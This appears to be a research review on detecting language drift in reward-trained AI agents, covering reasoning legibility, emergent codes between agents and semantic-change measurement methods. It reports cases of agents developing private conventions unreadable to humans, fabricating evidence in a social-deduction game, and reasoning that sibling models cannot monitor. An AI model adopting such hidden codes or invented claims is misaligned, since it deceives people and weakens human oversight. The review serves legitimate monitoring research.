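The proof starts from the model with the highest possible reward, which always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, and a model that never does so has infinite drift under this definition, so no model with finite drift can be optimal. Mixing a little of the optimal model into a model with finite drift raises its reward. If that model already had the highest reward possible within its drift limit, the mixture must exceed the limit.

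Nothing in this argument concerns the working. Suppose that people solving the egg problem always write a correct working but slip in the final answer 10% of the time, writing 60 instead of 53. A model writes exactly the same workings with the same frequencies and makes the slip less often:

| Model's error rate | Expected reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.53 bits |
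| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1.52 bits |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The drift goes to infinity even though every working stays perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changed answers alone can satisfy the theorem. Their argument for counting answers as drift was about mistaken human workings, so it doesn't apply here, where every working is correct.

They nevertheless conclude that it may be impossible to make reasoning text easier to monitor without harming performance at the frontier. Theorem 3 doesn't support that conclusion, which would need a version of the theorem that counts drift only in the reasoning text. Theorem 1's construction suggests that such a version would be false in general, because the reward there is the same whatever the reasoning text looks like. They also say they haven't established how steeply drift must rise with reward on real tasks.

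In the translation games, seeded iterated learning preserved the English and also produced better German than unconstrained training, scoring 28.29 against 27.11. Theorem 3 concerns the highest reward any model could reach, but real training runs usually stop well short of it. Keeping the language ordinary may even help them reach a higher reward.

### Testing the idea on school mathematics

The theorems do not establish when drift happens. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it depends on whether the model can already do the task. If it can, RLVR only has to make the right behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening, and the language should barely change. If the task is new to the model, training has to find new behaviour, and the model may also pick up new ways of writing.

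The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with three small base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by people, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total. The two methods reached different accuracies, so they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, because a difference in language might otherwise have reflected only a difference in skill.

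They measured legibility as a stand-in for drift. They cut each working off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small models to read what remained and guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the writer's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. For "5 × 12 = 60 eggs, minus 7", a reader should guess 53. In a second version, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

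Each gap in the table is the area between the legibility curves for RLVR and fine-tuning at matched accuracy. A negative gap means that the RLVR workings were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Gap, outside readers | Gap, sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
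| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct answer even if the model then went on to invent more questions, as all three base models did. By that measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. As the hypothesis predicts, their workings became harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning, while Qwen's did not.

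This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but the evidence is one exception among three models. Qwen was also the largest of the three and by far the most accurate, and either could explain the difference. A better test would vary how new the task is for a single model.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is drift in meaning, because legibility can fall even when no word has changed its meaning. Fine-tuned models copy the style of human solutions, which the readers may find easier to continue. The RLVR workings that Sullivan and Koller print are often wordy or badly reasoned rather than in a new language. For example, Llama writes "2 - 25 = 23" for a person who has 2 fewer jewels than 25. This could be a new convention for subtraction or a mistake that happens to end in the right number. Gemma, asked how many friends Lily and Amy have together, gives Lily 100 friends instead of 50 and then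 adds 20 to reach the correct total of 120.

Sibling runs of Llama and Gemma trained by RLVR were worse at reading each other's workings than fine-tuned siblings were, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a model trained on the same data couldn't be relied on to monitor its sibling. But the gap could also arise because fine-tuned runs all imitate the same human workings, which should make them easy for each other to read, or because RLVR workings are harder for any model to read. We still need to know how well each run reads its own partial workings under the same test. If a run could read its own workings easily but its siblings couldn't, that would be good evidence of a private language.

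Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models are small, that they used only one dataset, and that the drift is much milder than the illegible passages in some frontier models' reasoning. They also note that the three outside readers have had further training of their own and may have drifted too, although they consider it very unlikely that all three drifted the same way. They ran no experiment on Theorem 3.

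### Language models trained together

Few studies have trained several language models together for reward and then examined their messages. The most informative is *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a version of *Among Us*. In this version, four crewmates try to identify one impostor. After someone finds a body, the players discuss it in free text and vote to eject a suspect. The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the researchers first had to deal with several failures in the models' language.

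When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the crewmates wrote random tokens after only a few rounds of training. They also stopped improving at the game, so the random tokens were damage rather than a useful code. In other runs, the names of game actions appeared in the discussion as a side effect of training, which had made those tokens more likely during play.

In another failure, crewmates that all trained together sometimes developed a real convention of sending blank lines during the discussion. Only the impostor still spoke, so they voted out whoever said anything and won almost every game. A blank line meant "I am one of you" to the other crewmates, though it would convey nothing to a human reader. This is a very pure case of pragmatic drift, and no measure of word meaning would detect it because the messages contain no words. Sarkar and colleagues prevented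 it by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the others always had a partner that hadn't learned the convention.

Even the successful crewmates sometimes made up evidence, which Sarkar and colleagues describe as lying. Crewmates were rewarded for speaking according to how much more strongly the other crewmates then suspected the true impostor, so a false statement that pointed to the right player earned as much as a true one. But if crewmates wrote "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" whenever they suspected Green, and the others treated it as a vote of suspicion, the sentence would have changed its meaning. Nobody has tested whether the crewmates were lying or the meaning had changed, and the researchers give no counts for any of these behaviours.

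Two other recent papers address the question indirectly. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) taught agents a small human-defined language while they trained together on a hunting game. When researchers inserted words such as "north", the agents mostly moved in the correct direction, which suggests that continued language teaching can keep word meanings stable. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models to shorten their descriptions of things they mention repeatedly, as people do. One model's messages shrank by 26% over six repetitions. Without that training, the models often made their messages longer.

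Stronger models can now shorten their language without any training, if they have a reason to. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments, and each character they sent used up one second of their time. The agents ran on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4, and in some runs they could discuss their performance between rounds. With 2,000 characters per round and no discussion, their messages had an average perplexity of 320 under an older English-language model. With 150 characters and a discussion, the average was about 1,700, and people could no longer understand the messages.

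The agents' weights never changed, so this isn't drift during training. But the experiment isolates the effect of length pressure well, because the same models stayed in English when they had plenty of room and left it when space was tight. Weaker models such as Llama-3.3-70B didn't invent codes even under pressure, but they could learn an existing one by watching other agents use it. If developers train agents for reward on tasks that penalize long messages, a code that now lasts for one conversation could become part of the model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't test that, and it would be a natural next experiment.

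## Comparing word meanings between two bodies of text

Legibility tests and translation scores cover whole messages, so they can show that an agent's language has changed without identifying the words responsible. Linguists who study historical text need a score for each word that estimates how much its meaning changed between two periods. Kutuzov and colleagues describe early work that tracked only how often a word occurred, but a word can change meaning without becoming more or less common. Later methods use embeddings to compare the word's contexts. Some compute one embedding per word for each period, and others compute one for every occurrence.

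### One vector per word

An embedding's list of numbers is also called a *vector*. To learn one vector per word, historical studies often use a small neural network called *skip-gram*. In Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019), *A Wind of Change*, which compares many methods, the procedure runs as follows. A program goes through the text and records each word w together with each word c that occurs within a few places of it. Every word gets two vectors, v_w for the word itself and v_c for its role as a neighbour. Training then adjusts all the vectors to make this sum as large as possible:

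Σ_{(w,c) in D} log σ(v_c · v_w) + Σ_{(w,c) in D′} log σ(−v_c · v_w)

- D is the collection of pairs found in the text, and D′ is a collection of pairs made up at random.
- v_c · v_w is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For example, "broadcast" and "seed" might occur together in an old farming manual. If the dot product of their vectors is 2, σ is 0.88, and if it is −2, σ is 0.12. Training raises σ for words that occur together, so it turns these two vectors towards each other. It does the opposite for random pairs. Words that share many neighbours therefore end up with similar vectors.

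However, the sum depends only on the dot products, which don't change if we rotate all the vectors together. Training starts from random numbers and can end at any of these equally good arrangements, so two runs on identical text produce different vectors. Words can still keep the same nearest neighbours, according to *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014). If we compare a word's vector from the 1900s directly with its vector from the 1990s, we mostly measure how the two spaces happen to be rotated relative to each other.

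A two-dimensional example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that "seed", "field" and "news" kept exactly the same meanings between two periods, but the second training run turned the whole space a quarter-turn anticlockwise:

| Word | First period | Second period | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| field | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
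| news | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

"Seed" and "field" are 0.2 apart in both periods, and all the other relationships are also the same. All three words still appear to have changed completely, because a cosine distance of 1 between periods is typical of unrelated words.

*Space alignment* makes separately trained embeddings comparable. (It has nothing to do with the alignment of AI with human aims.) The standard technique is *orthogonal Procrustes*, an older mathematical method that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, applied to embeddings from different decades. Write X for the table of numbers, or matrix, whose columns are the first-period vectors, and Y for the same matrix from the second period. The technique finds

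R = argmin ‖QX − Y‖, over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so R brings the first-period vectors as close as possible to their second-period counterparts. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Stretching the space could change the relationships between words within one period, which the researchers want to compare.

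This problem has an exact solution. When we expand the square of ‖QX − Y‖, only one term depends on Q, and making the gap small turns out to be the same as making the total dot product between the turned vectors and their targets large. To find the best R, we compute YXᵀ and split it into three matrices, UΣVᵀ, with a standard routine called singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ only stretches. Leaving out the stretch gives

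R = UVᵀ

For the three words above, YXᵀ has the rows (−0.48, −1.36) and (1.64, 0.48). The solution R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Applying R to the first-period vectors reduces all three distances to zero.

Including a word whose meaning changed can distort the alignment. One of Hamilton and colleagues' examples is "broadcast", which referred to scattering seeds in the early 20th century and later to transmitting signals. Suppose its vector moves from (0.96, 0.28), close to "seed", to (−0.96, 0.28), close to "news" in the turned space. If we align the spaces using only the three stable words, "broadcast" gets a distance of 0.46 and the others stay at zero. If we include "broadcast" in the fit, the best rotation is about 13 degrees off, so the distance for "broadcast" falls to 0.28 and each stable word gets a false distance of 0.03.

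The technique depends on most words keeping their meanings, an assumption that *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* states explicitly. A single changed word among thousands would hardly affect the rotation, but if a large part of the vocabulary shifts in the same direction, the alignment will hide some of the shift.

After alignment, a word's score is the cosine distance between its two vectors. Hamilton and colleagues tested this approach on 28 known changes by checking whether pairs of words, such as "gay" and "homosexual", had moved closer together or further apart as expected. With 850 billion words of English from Google Books, skip-gram got every direction right, and 89% of the movements were statistically significant. With a smaller but still very large collection of 410 million words, which was carefully balanced, it got 87.5% of the directions right, and only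 50% were significant.

Finding changes without a list of candidates was harder. Hamilton and colleagues judged seven of the ten words with the highest skip-gram change scores between the 1900s and the 1990s to be real changes. One was "headed", whose meaning had shifted from the top of a body to a direction of travel. Another word, "romance", scored highly only because some scans of fiction included advertisements on the covers.

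The 2019 comparison by Schlechtweg and colleagues used a stricter test. People had rated uses of 22 German words, and the researchers used these ratings to rank the words by how much each one's meaning had changed between 1750–1799 and 1850–1899. They compared each method's ranking with the human one using *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Skip-gram with Procrustes alignment and cosine distance did best, at 0.87. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector before the alignment also helped. Without any alignment, the average correlation over several types of embedding fell from 0.62 to 0.25.

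That 0.87 came from the best of many combinations of settings, though, and skip-gram averaged only 0.50 across all of them. A researcher without a human ranking to tune the settings against should expect a score between the two.

The two bodies of text don't have to come from different periods, so the same methods might work on an agent's checkpoints. Schlechtweg and colleagues also compared general German with cooking recipes, where "Form" usually means a baking tin instead of a shape. The best correlation was 0.85.

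### Comparing words without aligning two spaces

The simplest way to avoid alignment is to count each word's neighbours. In a table that counts how often "cart" occurs near "horse" and near "engine", the columns mean the same thing in every period, so the rows can be compared directly. But this was much less accurate when Hamilton and colleagues searched for words that had changed meaning. Only one of the ten highest-scoring words under a count-based method had really changed. Several others, such as "know", occurred in different contexts because the style of fiction had changed, with no clear change in meaning.

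*Compass training* keeps the learned vectors but ties them to a common reference. Skip-gram and similar networks learn two vectors for every word. Researchers first train on the text from all periods together, then freeze one of the two sets of vectors, the compass, and learn the other set afresh for each period. Because every period's vectors are trained to fit the same frozen set, they all end up in the same space. *QMUL-SDS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020), which tested several methods on Italian, used an early version called TWEC and compared its vectors directly, with no mapping between periods. A later version, CADE, extends the idea to texts that differ in something other than time.

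In *temporal referencing*, a researcher studying "broadcast" replaces it with "broadcast_1900" in the old text and "broadcast_1990" in the new text, leaves all other words unchanged, and trains a single set of embeddings on both texts. The two labels then get separate vectors in the same space. The 2019 comparison tested a similar method, *word injection*, which replaces the word with a placeholder in only one of the texts, and found that it consistently did worse than Procrustes alignment. Schlechtweg and colleagues point out that this contradicts an earlier result on artificial data, so it isn't clear which approach is better in general.

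These methods still assume that most words are stable. The frozen vectors in compass training and the unlabelled words in temporal referencing have the same representation in every period. If "seed" had also changed meaning, it would be a poor reference point for "broadcast".

An alternative to alignment is to train word vectors on the old text and then continue training them on the new text, so that a vector should move only if the word's contexts have changed. In the 2019 comparison, this method failed almost completely, with an average correlation of −0.02 on the historical words. The researchers suspect that frequent words moved further because the network updated them more often. Hamilton and colleagues had earlier reported a negligible difference between this method and alignment.

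A different approach is to compare a word's nearest neighbours. Neighbours don't depend on how a space is turned, so we can list the closest words in each period and count how many occur in both lists. Hamilton and colleagues print the five nearest neighbours of the French word "asile" for two decades:

| Decade | Nearest neighbours of "asile" |
|---|---|
| 1900s | refuge, asiles, hospice, vieillards (old people), infirmerie (infirmary) |
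| 1990s | demandeurs (applicants), refuge, hospice, visas, admission |

Two of the five neighbours, "refuge" and "hospice", are in both lists. The others suggest that the word's meaning has moved from homes for the old and sick towards political asylum. For the English word "wanting", whose meaning moved from "lacking" to "wishing", the two lists have no neighbours in common.

The big advantage of these lists over a distance score is that anyone can read them and judge whether a change is real. However, a simple count ignores how close each neighbour is. The 2019 comparison tested a more refined version, which measures the word's similarity to every neighbour in both lists and compares the two sets of similarities. On the historical German words, its average correlation was 0.62, against 0.72 for cosine distance after alignment. It is a good choice when alignment isn't possible, and it is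 also useful for checking results obtained with alignment.

*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes alignment followed by cosine distance as still the predominant approach. But any method with one vector per word mixes the word's senses. If "cell" acquires the sense of a telephone, its vector moves, and we can't tell from the vector whether every use changed a little or a few uses changed completely.

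### One vector per use

A language model can compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it. For example, "cell" gets one vector in a sentence about prisons and a quite different one in a sentence about phones. The same fixed model processes both bodies of text, so all the vectors are already in the same space.

A word now has two sets of vectors, A from one period and B from the other, with |A| and |B| vectors in them. The most common way to compare the sets is the *average pairwise distance* (APD). We pair every use in A with every use in B and average the cosine distances δ:

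APD(A, B) = (1 / (|A|·|B|)) · Σ_{a in A} Σ_{b in B} δ(a, b)

The *distance between averages* is simpler. We average all the vectors in A, do the same for B, and take the distance between the results:

δ(μ(A), μ(B)), where μ(A) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a in A} a

In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) argue that both measures can hide a change that affects only some of a word's uses. They propose two alternatives. The *nearest-match distance* matches each use to the most similar use in the other period, then averages the distances between matches in both directions. The *one-to-one distance* also pairs similar uses, but each use can belong to only one pair.

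The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that a word has two unrelated senses, and that every use of one sense has the vector (1, 0) and every use of the other has (0, 1). Here are the scores for three invented words:

| What happens to the word | APD | Distance between averages | Nearest match | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses stay at 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senses go from 90% and 10% to 40% and 60% | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 |
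| One general sense, halfway between the two, splits evenly into both | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

APD gives the unchanged word a score of 0.50, which is higher than its score for the word that split, because half of the unchanged word's pairs combine different senses. The distance between averages handles the unchanged word correctly but misses the split, since the two new senses average out to the old one. The nearest-match distance detects the split but misses the change in proportions, because every use still has an identical counterpart in the other period.

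In this example, only the one-to-one distance gets all three words right. Real vectors are much messier, and two uses of the same sense never have identical vectors. The example still shows that a high APD doesn't mean much until we know how varied the word's uses were within each period. Some researchers therefore correct APD for the number and variety of a word's senses.

### Sorting uses into senses

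Another method sorts a word's uses into senses and then compares how common each sense is. *The LSCD Benchmark* (Schlechtweg, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into three steps. First, a model rates how similar the word's meaning is in pairs of sentences. Next, a clustering program groups uses with similar meanings, and each group counts as a sense. The program clusters the uses from both periods together, so that a sense has the same label in each. Finally, the researcher compares the proportions of the senses in the two periods.

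The usual way to compare the proportions is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It avoids the infinite values of KL divergence by comparing each period with a mixture of the two. If P and Q are the proportions of the senses in the two periods and M = ½(P + Q) is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½·D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½·D_KL(Q ‖ M)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no senses in common), and the order of the two periods doesn't affect it.

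Suppose that "cell" refers to a small room in 90% of its uses in the old text and to a unit of a living body in 10%, and that these shares change to 40% and 60%. The average M is 65% and 35%. The calculation is

- D_KL(P ‖ M) = 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.65) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.35) ≈ 0.242
- D_KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.4·log₂(0.4/0.65) + 0.6·log₂(0.6/0.35) ≈ 0.186
- JS(P, Q) = ½·0.242 + ½·0.186 ≈ 0.214 bits

Many papers report the square root of this number, the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is about 0.46 here. The two names are easy to confuse, and a divergence of 0.46 would mean a much larger change.

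Sense clusters are easier to interpret than an average distance, because a person can read the sentences in each group and see which sense has grown. Their weakness is that the program can split one sense in two or merge two senses, which makes every later number wrong. Partly for this reason, the most accurate systems for ranking words by degree of change skip clustering and compute APD or a similar measure directly.

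### What XL-LEXEME adds

The vector that an ordinary language model computes for a word reflects its meaning, but can also depend on the topic, the grammar of the sentence and the spelling. XL-LEXEME (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023) is a multilingual model with extra training to make its vectors mainly reflect the meaning of one word.

The training data consist of pairs of sentences that contain the same word, with a label that records whether the word has the same meaning in both. Special markers around the word indicate which one matters. The model computes one vector per sentence, and for a pair at cosine distance δ the loss is

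ℓ = ½·[y·δ² + (1 − y)·max(0, 0.5 − δ)²]

where y is 1 if the meanings are the same and 0 if they differ. A pair with the same meaning at distance 0.2 has a loss of 0.02, and training pulls the two vectors together. A pair with different meanings at that distance has a loss of 0.045, and training pushes them apart until they reach 0.5, where the loss is zero.

Cassotti and colleagues also trained a *cross-encoder*, which processes both sentences of a pair at once. This can be more accurate for a single pair, but every pair requires a separate computation. Comparing 200 uses from each period would take 40,000 computations per word. XL-LEXEME processes each sentence once, which takes only 400 computations, and then calculates the APD from the stored vectors.

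Cassotti and colleagues trained their model on pairs that included no historical text. They assumed that a model that can distinguish present-day senses can also distinguish a word's old senses from its new ones. The only way to check this is to compare the model's scores with the judgments of people who have read the old sentences.

### Human ratings and SemEval-2020

The DURel (Diachronic Usage Relatedness) framework asks people to compare two uses of a word, which is easier than judging how much the word has changed over a century. An annotator reads both uses and rates how closely their meanings are related, from 1 (unrelated) through 2 (distantly related) and 3 (closely related) to 4 (identical). If pairs from different periods get low ratings on average, the word's meaning has probably changed. The 2019 comparison's ranking of 22 German words came from 1,320 such pairs, and its five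 annotators' ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.66.

*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) used a larger version of this approach for the field's first shared competition. It covered 37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish words. For the three modern languages, the organizers drew up to 100 uses of each word from each period, and annotators rated pairs of them. A program then grouped the uses into senses, as far as possible keeping pairs rated 3 or 4 together and separating pairs rated 1 or 2. The project took about 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours of work.

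In the first task, systems had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense. In the second, they had to rank the words by how much the proportions of their senses had changed, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance. The two measures can give very different results. The Swedish word "ledning" gained a sense, but a fairly rare one, so its distance was only 0.34. The German word "Eintagsfliege" ("mayfly") didn't gain or lose a sense, but its distance was 0.66 because the counts of its two main senses went from 12 and 45 in the old sample to 85 and 6 in the new one.

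Thirty-three teams submitted 186 systems. The best average accuracy on the first task was 68.7%, compared with 57.6% for answering "no change" for every word. The best average correlation on the second task was 0.527. The top systems all used one vector per word, which surprised the organizers. They suggested that researchers didn't yet know how best to use vectors that represent single uses of a word, and that the competition's text was poorly suited to such vectors because its sentences were in random order and its words were reduced to their dictionary forms.

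XL-LEXEME supports that explanation. These are its correlations on the second task, together with those of the competition's winner and the cross-encoder:

| System | English | German | Swedish | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2020 (one vector per word) | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

XL-LEXEME did well even in Swedish, perhaps because its training pairs included related languages, though not Swedish itself. In Latin, though, its ranking was no better than chance, while the older method still worked to some extent. The underlying model had been trained on little Latin, and the training pairs contained nothing similar. XL-LEXEME may therefore be unreliable on other text unlike its training data, possibly including the messages of an agent that has drifted far from ordinary language.

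The test has weaknesses. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found that the competition's software had sometimes confused nouns with verbs, so that "without landing" counted as a use of the noun "land". In 100 lines of the older Swedish text, they counted 212 words that scanning had garbled. They also argue that the official answers missed a change in the German word "Seminar", whose meaning had shifted from a university department to the courses taught there.

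The word lists are also very short. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 on the 37 English words is compatible with a true value between 0.21 and 0.71. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.57 to 0.87 for XL-LEXEME's English result, which is clearly better than chance. Cassotti and colleagues also found that its lead over the competition's systems was statistically significant in English and German. But a difference of a few hundredths between two modern systems is very weak evidence that one is better.

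### How close are these methods to human agreement?

In the SemEval data, annotators' ratings of the same pairs correlated at 0.52 in English, 0.60 in German and 0.58 in Swedish. XL-LEXEME's higher scores of 0.76, 0.88 and 0.75 don't show that it outperforms people, because they are for rankings of whole words rather than ratings of single pairs. Each word's official score combines hundreds of ratings, so much of the disagreement over single pairs averages out. A fairer comparison would have two separate groups of annotators each rank the words and then measure how well their rankings agree.

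*The LSCD Benchmark* makes it easier to test systems for lexical semantic change detection (LSCD) in the same way. It brings together 20 datasets in eight languages and lets researchers test the rating of pairs, the clustering and the final change scores separately. In the current version of the paper, Schlechtweg and colleagues compare XL-LEXEME with several other models. APD was clearly the best way to turn ratings of pairs into a change score. XL-DURel, a newer model from 2025, did slightly better than XL-LEXEME. It was trained on the full range of human ratings instead of just "same" or "different".

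The lead isn't very secure. XL-DURel was trained on many of the same datasets, so the researchers could test it only on the few words they had held back. One Swedish dataset had just two test words left, and with two words a correlation can only be 1 or −1. In English, XL-LEXEME was ahead on an older version of the annotations and XL-DURel on a newer one.

Goworek and Dubossarsky compared the measures on datasets in seven languages. They found no clear advantage for APD with XL-LEXEME, where its average correlation was 0.635, against 0.643 for the distance between averages. The one-to-one distance gave the best result, 0.694, after they reduced each word's vectors to the few directions in which they varied most. That figure is probably a little too high, because it was the best of 16 combinations of measure and vector type tested on the same words. The new measures also did better than the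 older ones with models that had no special training in word senses, at about 0.40 against 0.35. The benchmark's developers plan to add the new measures, which would allow a direct test.

Other recent work has returned to methods that a linguist can inspect. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, count the words that are grammatically related to the target word, such as its object. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) counts the types of situation that the word describes. Both report better results than several embedding models. Researchers can also explain the scores by looking at which relations or situations became more common.

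A general-purpose language model can also do the annotators' job. The researcher gives it two sentences and asks whether the word means the same in both. The review *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Periti and colleagues tried many ways of prompting ChatGPT. The results were promising, but smaller models that compute embeddings were still more accurate, especially for subtle changes over short periods. Schlechtweg and colleagues mention another 2025 study in which language models matched specialised systems on some datasets but needed too much computation for large collections.

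The most recent test is in *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), which studies changes in scientific terms. Three language models and several experts judged terms from astrophysics and language processing. The paper concludes that the models' judgments are informative but not stable enough to replace human ones. In astrophysics, agreement with the experts depended heavily on the model. But the experts agreed with each other no better than with the models.

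The models already meet that standard, but only because the experts themselves often disagree. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the paper probably understates how well language models can now annotate. Phan-Tat and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise: a language model makes the first round of judgments, then experts check and correct them.

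Good agreement on a chosen list of words doesn't guarantee good results on a whole vocabulary. The SemEval organizers picked their words in advance and paired each changed word with a stable one of similar frequency. Even so, some systems' scores correlated above 0.8 with word frequency or change in frequency, so those systems were partly measuring how common a word was. Goworek and Dubossarsky also cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues that applied such systems to full vocabularies. Many of the highest-scoring words had not changed meaning, and their scores reflected a change of topic or field. Hamilton and colleagues had met the same problem with "male", which scored highly because writers in the 1990s used it in discussions of gender equality. Control corpora, in which no word has changed meaning, can show how high such false scores get.

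## Choosing samples and baselines across checkpoints

Researchers who study an agent can load a saved checkpoint, give it prompts and collect as many messages as they need, whereas historical linguists have to use whatever text survives from each decade. The messages from one checkpoint form a *time slice*, like the books from one decade. This control over the text removes many causes of false scores, but two slices can still differ in their tasks, settings or number of messages, and any of these differences can look like a change of meaning.

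### Collecting comparable messages

Every checkpoint should get the same prompts. If a warehouse agent were given prompts about furniture at an early checkpoint and medicines at a later one, the words around "clear" would differ even if the agent still used "clear" to mean "empty". The prompts should also be new to the model, because it may have learned particular answers to the prompts used in training.

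Conversations between agents need more care because one unusual early message can send two conversations from the same prompt in different directions. To avoid this, researchers can store a conversation, replay it up to some point and have each checkpoint write only the next message. However, a late checkpoint that reads old messages may copy their usage, and a private convention may appear only when two agents from late checkpoints talk freely. It is therefore worth collecting both replayed and free conversations and scoring them separately.

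The sampling settings also need to stay fixed. *Temperature*, for example, controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an agent calls a bare shelf "clear" with probability 0.8 and "empty" with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06. The agent now says "empty" less than a third as often, though the model hasn't changed. Changing the length limits, instructions or available tools can also shift word frequencies in this way.

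Each word should contribute the same number of uses at every checkpoint, because small samples give less exact averages and the error looks like drift. Suppose that two uses of a word at one checkpoint are 0.3 apart on average. If their vectors have length 1, their average dot product is 0.7. Now we average n uses, then average another n from the same checkpoint. The dot product of the two averages is still about 0.7, but the squared length of each average is about 0.7 + 0.3/n, because each use is also multiplied by itself. The distance between the averages is therefore roughly

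1 − 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3/n) = 0.3/(0.7n + 0.3)

This is 0.021 for 20 uses, 0.004 for 100 and 0.0002 for 2,000. A word that became rarer during training would seem to drift faster and faster, even if its meaning never changed. Average pairwise distance (APD) doesn't have this bias, since its expected value here is 0.3 for any n. But it still varies more from sample to sample when n is small.

The problem also occurs in real data. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled posts from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, several times a day in April and May 2026. Kopteva calculated each sample's entropy, a measure of how evenly the posts spread their words over the vocabulary. The usable April samples all had 750 posts. In May the sample size varied, and its correlation with entropy was 0.94. The average entropy fell by 0.035 bits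 from April to May, but leaving out six small samples turned the fall into a rise of 0.050 bits. Kopteva then recalculated the entropy from random draws of 703 tokens per sample, using each sample's 200 most frequent words. This time the average fell by 0.160 bits with the six small samples and by 0.172 bits without them, so the direction of the change no longer depended on those samples.

Researchers should also decide which words to measure before they see any scores. In their study of how fast words change, Hamilton and colleagues used only words that occurred more than 500 times in both decades and left out very common words such as "the". A similar minimum would work for checkpoints, but it would exclude words that the agent has only just started using or has almost dropped. These need a separate list, because a new code word would be among them. Choosing the highest-scoring words instead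 would also select those with the largest errors, so researchers who do this should measure the same words again in fresh messages.

The encoder, the model that turns each use of a word into a vector, should be the same frozen copy for every checkpoint. Training changes the agent's own internal vectors, so if those were used instead, a word could get a high score because the agent represents it differently, even if the agent uses it exactly as before.

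Finally, each agent needs a separate record of its word use. Suppose one agent uses "clear" for empty shelves, with the vector (1, 0), and another uses it for instructions it has understood, with the vector (0, 1). If their shares of the uses go from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the average vector across both agents moves by a cosine distance of 0.14, although neither agent has changed how it uses the word.

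*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on Moltbook, based on about 18 weeks of posts from 42 communities. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the communities and less alike in eight others. But agents who stayed for a long time didn't become more similar to each other. Newcomers already wrote like the community they joined, and agents whose posts fitted in well stayed active for longer. If all the posts were pooled, much of what looked like a change in the agents' language would be a change in which agents were writing.

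### Fixed and moving references

A drift score also needs a reference point. We can compare each checkpoint with a fixed one, usually the last checkpoint before reward training, or with the one just before it. If v_t is a word's vector at checkpoint t and δ is the cosine distance, the two scores are

fixed: δ(v_0, v_t)  moving: δ(v_{t−1}, v_t)

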